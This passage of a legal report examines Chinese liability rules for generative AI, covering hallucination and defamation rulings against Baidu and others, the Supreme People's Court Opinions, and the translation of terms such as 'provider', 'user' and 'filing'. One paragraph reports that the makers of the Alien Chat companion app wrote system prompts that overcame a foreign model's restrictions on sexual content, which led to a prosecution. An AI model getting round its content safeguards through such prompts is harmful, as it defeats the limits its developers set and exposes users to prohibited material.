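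工人日报's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reports that, in assessing fault, the court said providers must strictly review content the law prohibits but found no clear legal duty to guarantee the accuracy of other content. The company had warned users about errors and used the industry's usual methods to reduce them. Neither party appealed the judgment, which CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates to December 2025 and Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates to January 2026.

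The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court reached a different result in a case against Baidu, the search company. From September 2024, searches for a Nanjing lawyer named Li produced an "AI answer" with the false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison. One version gave his crime as causing an explosion. The answer appeared beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. 法治网's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly, but that the false claims never fully disappeared.

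Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that it provided a neutral technical service. The court rejected this defence. According to 工人日报, it held that Baidu had actively combined and processed information and displayed the result, which made it the "content producer and publisher" and gave it a higher duty to check for risks. Li had asked Baidu to post an apology on its home page for eight months and to pay 150,000 yuan for lost working time, plus damages for mental distress. The court ordered only a written apology, citing the early stage of the technology and Baidu's later corrective steps.

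MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the ruling did not impose strict liability, under which Baidu would have been liable even without fault. The case differs from the Hangzhou one mainly in the harm and the warning signs. A wrong campus is an ordinary error that the user could check, while a criminal record attached to a named person's photograph is an obvious danger to reputation, and Li had complained about it. 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports that Li later said he had received the apology, but that his name now appeared to be blocked in the AI service. Such a block would prevent true answers about him as well as the false one.

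Users can be liable too. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！* (2026) describes a man who asked an AI to write a video script about a livestreamer's death and published it without checking the claims. The script accused the livestreamer's team of pushing him to work against medical advice. The court ordered the man to apologise and pay compensation to the agency behind the team.

### Notice under the SPC Opinions

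On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (the SPC Opinions), which give lower courts a common approach to AI disputes. Article 3 makes fault the normal basis of liability unless a statute provides otherwise. Courts should consider, among other things, how autonomous the system is, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm and what was technically possible.

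Article 7 covers output that harms personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. A provider that receives notice from the injured person must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the generation of the content, or it is liable for the harm. The notice must include initial evidence and the sender's real identity. A user who deliberately prompts the model to produce harmful content is liable, and the provider can also become liable if it ignores a notice.

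This adapts the "safe harbour" in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which protects a platform that acts promptly after a complaint about a user's post. According to 央视新闻, Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained at the press conference that a provider cannot know every prompt in advance or check the huge volume of output item by item, but it can act once somebody has identified the problem.

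The safe harbour is in tension with Article 9 of the Interim Measures, because a producer normally answers for its own content from the start, whereas the safe harbour was designed for companies that carry other people's content. Both rules can apply because they govern different relationships. Article 9 imposes a regulatory duty, which the CAC can enforce even if no victim has complained. Article 7 of the Opinions concerns what a provider owes the injured person, which depends on fault under the Civil Code. If a chatbot falsely says that someone has a criminal conviction, the CAC could order the provider to correct the problem immediately, but the provider might owe the victim no damages unless it ignored a proper notice.

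The separation is not complete, because courts use the Interim Measures to judge whether a provider took enough care, as the Guangzhou court did. Article 7 also does not limit liability to cases where the provider was notified. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's judicial committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers platforms that knew or should have known of an infringement. A provider that overlooks an obvious risk could therefore be liable even if no one had complained.

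The result in Nanjing fits the new rule, since Li complained and the false content remained. The court's broader reasoning is harder to reconcile with the rule, because a higher duty to check content before displaying it goes beyond waiting for notice. After the Opinions, that duty probably has the best chance of surviving where the danger is obvious, as when a search answer accuses a named person of a crime.

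### Developers and providers in the Opinions

Under Article 2 of the SPC Opinions, courts should divide liability reasonably among developers, providers and users. They should consider differences between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones, including how far each party can control the risks. The Interim Measures contain no such distinction.

The court takes a similar approach to copyright. 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) lists factors for dividing liability, including the type of service, the source of the training data, each party's involvement, the precautions taken and the profits. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, said that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care, according to 新京报's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). Under this approach, a court would examine A's choice of training data and B's filters separately.

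Developers who release free open-source code modules and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks may avoid all liability. This could help lab E, which publishes model weights without running a service, if courts treat weights like code modules.

Article 7 refers only to the provider and the user. If a victim notifies B, B can block the false statement in its own chatbot, but another app that calls A's model may repeat it. The victim therefore has good reason to notify both companies.

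### How much a provider should pay

The legal scholar Xu Wei argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* (徐伟, 2026) that when a model generates harmful content by itself, the provider's liability should be limited to low damages, normally without compensation for mental distress. He reasons that the provider has usually acted negligently rather than intentionally, and that a conversation with one user has a limited audience. He uses "provider" broadly, to include developers, application companies and deployers.

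Xu would also exclude harm that a third party causes by spreading the output, because the third party should pay for it. The victim would pay for the first notice to the provider, but could recover the cost of later notices if the provider failed to act. Compensation for possible future repetitions would depend on how likely the model was to generate the same content again.

Xu's argument about limited audiences is strongest for private chats and weaker for a search service like Baidu's, which can show the same false answer to anyone who looks up a person's name. Xu also thinks an apology is unsuitable and prefers a correction, either sent to users who saw the content or posted on a public page. The Nanjing court did order an apology, but its refusal of damages is close to the restraint Xu recommends. A correction would arguably have done more for Li's reputation than a letter of apology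 addressed to him.

### The AI companion prosecution

People who did not train the model can also be criminally liable. The makers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, connected it to a language model from abroad and wrote system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that overcame its restrictions on sexual content, according to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). On 3 December 2026 a Shanghai appeal court changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing and disseminating it, but left one defendant's sentence at four years and the other's at 18 months.

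## How the term is translated

Translators usually render 提供者 as "provider". This is accurate, but the EU's AI Act uses the same word for a different party. Translators also disagree on what to call the two procedures that a provider may have to complete, which has made some published figures misleading.

### The Chinese term word by word

In 生成式人工智能服务提供者, 生成式 means "generative", 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 服务 means "service". The last part, 提供者, combines the verb 提供 ("to provide") with 者, a suffix for whoever does something. The whole term means "one who provides generative AI services".

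The English translation has to keep the word "service", because "generative AI provider" sounds like a company that supplies models. "Generative AI developer" would exclude a company that runs its chatbot on another company's API. Both the suffix 者 and "provider" can refer to a company or an individual.

The Chinese original of TC260-003, the standards committee's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), also gives "service provider" as the English for 服务提供者. One drawback is that English readers know the phrase from "internet service provider", a company that carries other people's content, but the Interim Measures give the generative AI provider the heavier responsibility of a content producer.

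From Article 7 onwards, the Measures shorten the term to 提供者, and translators write "provider". A reader who sees only one article may not realise that it means a service provider.

### English versions of Article 22

AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an archived copy of the translation by the website China Law Translate. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* is a separate translation. Laney Zhang's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023), written for the US Library of Congress, gives the definition in English. The law firm Sidley hosts an English copy of the CAC's web page, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which is apparently a machine translation. It translates 令, here meaning an official order,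 as "make".

The versions differ most in the clause about APIs:

| Version | How a provider may offer the service |
|---|---|
| China Law Translate | "through programmable interfaces and other means" |
| Library of Congress | "through the provision of a programmable interface or other means" |
| Digital Policy Alert | "by providing artificial intelligence programmable interfaces or other means" |
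| Machine translation | "by providing programmable interfaces etc." |

None of the four requires the provider to have developed the model, so a reader of any of them should conclude that B is a provider.

China Law Translate's shorter wording, "through programmable interfaces," obscures the purpose of the clause. The Chinese text refers to a party that provides the interface (通过提供可编程接口), as A does. The translation could also describe B, whose chatbot uses A's model through an interface. B meets the main definition anyway, but a reader could miss that the clause expressly includes A.

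"Other means" may also be too broad a translation of 等方式. The Chinese phrase leaves the list open, but it can imply that the other methods are comparable to the one named. "Other means" therefore makes it easier to argue that lab E, which only publishes model weights, is a provider.

The translations also differ on territory. Article 2 refers to the public 境内, literally "inside the borders". China Law Translate adds "[mainland]", while Digital Policy Alert writes "within the territory of the People's Republic of China", which could seem to include Hong Kong. In Chinese legal usage, 境内 excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan (translator's note to the draft law by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2024). A chatbot offered only in Hong Kong is therefore outside the Measures.

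Some of the more serious errors are in other articles. Digital Policy Alert omits the second paragraphs of Articles 11 and 14, which contain the provider's duties to handle personal data requests and to act against users who break the law. In Article 19, which covers what providers must explain about their training data, China Law Translate mistranslates 规模 ("scale") as "models".

In a summary for the Library of Congress, Zhang writes that providers must "apply to the CAC for a security assessment" under Article 17. The April 2023 draft required an application, but the final text requires providers to "carry out" (开展) the assessment, which they can do themselves.

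No English version of the Measures is legally binding. The seven agencies issued them in Chinese, and none of the 24 articles gives legal force to a translation. China Law Translate and Digital Policy Alert both label their translations unofficial.

### Why the EU's "provider" is a false match

Under *Article 3* in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed. The provider must also place the system or model on the EU market, or put the system into service, under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

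If company B builds a chatbot on company A's model and launches it in Europe under its own name, B is the provider of an AI system under the EU AI Act. B is also a "downstream provider" because it has integrated a model into a system. A is the provider of the general-purpose model. Both companies are providers in China too, but the EU terms distinguish the model from the system built on it.

Suppose B licenses a finished chatbot from A and puts it on B's own website unchanged, under A's name. Under EU law, A is the provider and B is probably only a deployer. Under Chinese law, B is still a provider because it offers the service to the public.

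The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) support this reading. An organisation that decides how and for what purpose to use a system can be a deployer without having technical control over it. But a company that offers a chatbot under its own name is a provider. So is a company that modifies another firm's system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name.

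A company can also be a provider in the EU but not in China. Firm C is outside the Chinese definition because its tool is only for its own staff. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation is a provider if it develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. Lab E is probably not a provider in China, but in the EU it could be the provider of a general-purpose model if it released the weights there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

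Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the provider must ensure that generated content has a machine-readable mark, while the deployer must tell people that a deepfake is artificial. Chinese law makes the provider responsible for both a visible label and metadata. A European company that assumed "provider" meant the same thing in China might add the metadata but omit the visible label.

### Why 使用者 is "user"

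使用者 is formed like 提供者, from 使用 ("to use") and 者. "Deployer" would be the wrong translation because the EU term excludes personal, non-professional use, while a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is a 使用者. A deployer in the EU sense can also be a provider in Chinese law, as B is when it runs A's finished chatbot.

The Chinese category of "user" overlaps with the EU category of "deployer". For example, an advertising agency that uses a chatbot to write slogans is a user under Chinese law and a deployer under EU law.

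The translation of "user" has a smaller problem. Article 9 requires a service agreement with users who register, and China Law Translate puts "(hereinafter 'users')" after the mention of registration, so a reader could conclude that later articles protect only people with accounts. In the Chinese text, the abbreviation directly follows the full term 生成式人工智能服务使用者, which Article 22 defines without mentioning registration. Article 11 is therefore better read as also protecting what an unregistered visitor types.

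### Developers in the scholars' draft laws

Two groups of Chinese scholars have drafted AI laws that distinguish developers, providers and users. Neither draft has legal force, but their English translations suggest possible names for the missing role.

A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the first, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The translation renders 研发者 as "researchers and developers", 提供者 as "providers" and 使用者 as "users". Several articles therefore contain the phrase "AI researchers, developers, and providers", which looks like three parties where the Chinese has two. Translating 研发者 as "developers" would avoid this.

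The translation also misplaces the word "only". In English, the term "refers only to" those who conduct research and development, but the Chinese definition covers those who conduct *only* (仅从事) such activities. Read literally, the Chinese definition would exclude DeepSeek, which also runs a chatbot. DeepSeek would be a provider under the draft, while the English suggests that it would fall under both terms.

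The Model Law's "provider" includes anyone who gives technical support for an AI service offered commercially or to the public. The deep synthesis provisions treat service providers and those who give technical support as separate roles, so "technical support provider" would be a misleading translation of their term 技术支持者.

The second draft, by Zhang and colleagues, uses "AI developers", "AI providers" and "AI users" in the English translation published by CSET. Developers develop AI products and services, and providers provide them. The draft would not apply to a person's use of AI for personal or family matters. It would also require the "user" of AI in an online news service to set up a system for approving what it releases. This "user" is closer to the EU's "deployer" than the "user" in the Interim Measures is.

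### When "registered" means "filed"

English reports often mix up 备案, the national filing, and 登记, the local registration. In July 2025, MLex called the national procedure registration and wrote that local offices had "recorded" another 233 applications (*China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator*). In January 2026, it called the two procedures filing and registration, respectively.

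| Procedure | 30 June 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National (备案) | 439 "registered" | 748 completed "filing" |
| Local (登记) | 233 "recorded" | 435 "registered" |

National filings rose by 70% and local registrations by 87%, but a reader who compared the two "registered" figures would think that the total had fallen from 439 to 435.

State media have used both "registered" and "filed" for the same services. In April 2025, CGTN and China Daily ran a report by the news agency Xinhua on the 346 services that had completed the national procedure. CGTN's headline was *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025), and China Daily's was *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The text under both headlines used "filed". Someone who saw only the headlines could count the same services twice.

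The separate algorithm filing (算法备案) in Article 17 adds to the confusion. *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an unofficial translation on the website Digital Watch, calls it "algorithm registration", so "registered" can refer to any of three procedures.

When the English is unclear, the description of the procedure is a better guide than its name. If local offices ran the procedure and it covered applications that call another company's model, any figure given is for 登记. The distinction matters when estimating how many models China has, because many registered applications may run on the same model.

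### "Security" or "safety" assessment

安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so an English text may call the assessment in Article 17 (安全评估) a "safety assessment" or a "security assessment". TC260 uses "security" in its own English titles. CSET prefers "safety" in its translation of GB/T 45654-2025, on the grounds that the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage.

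"Security assessment" is the better name for the procedure because it is the usual translation in Article 17 and because the assessment covers incitement to subversion and separatism, which most English readers would not associate with "safety". The Model Law's translators similarly chose "security" where 安全 concerned cybersecurity, data security or social stability.

### Recommended terms

| Chinese | Renderings in use | Recommended | Reason |
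|---|---|---|---|
| 生成式人工智能服务提供者 | generative AI service provider; provider | generative AI service provider, then "provider" | Shows that the party offers a service and need not have built the model |
| 使用者 | user | user | Includes private individuals, whom "deployer" excludes |
| 技术支持者 | technical supporter | technical supporter | Keeps the role separate from the provider |
| 研发者 (Model Law) | researchers and developers | developer | Names one party instead of two |
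| 备案 | filing; record filing; registration | filing | Leaves "registration" free for 登记 |
| 登记 | registration; recording | registration | Distinguishes the local procedure from the national filing |
| 安全评估 | security assessment; safety assessment | security assessment | Matches the usual translation of Article 17 and suits the political content tested |
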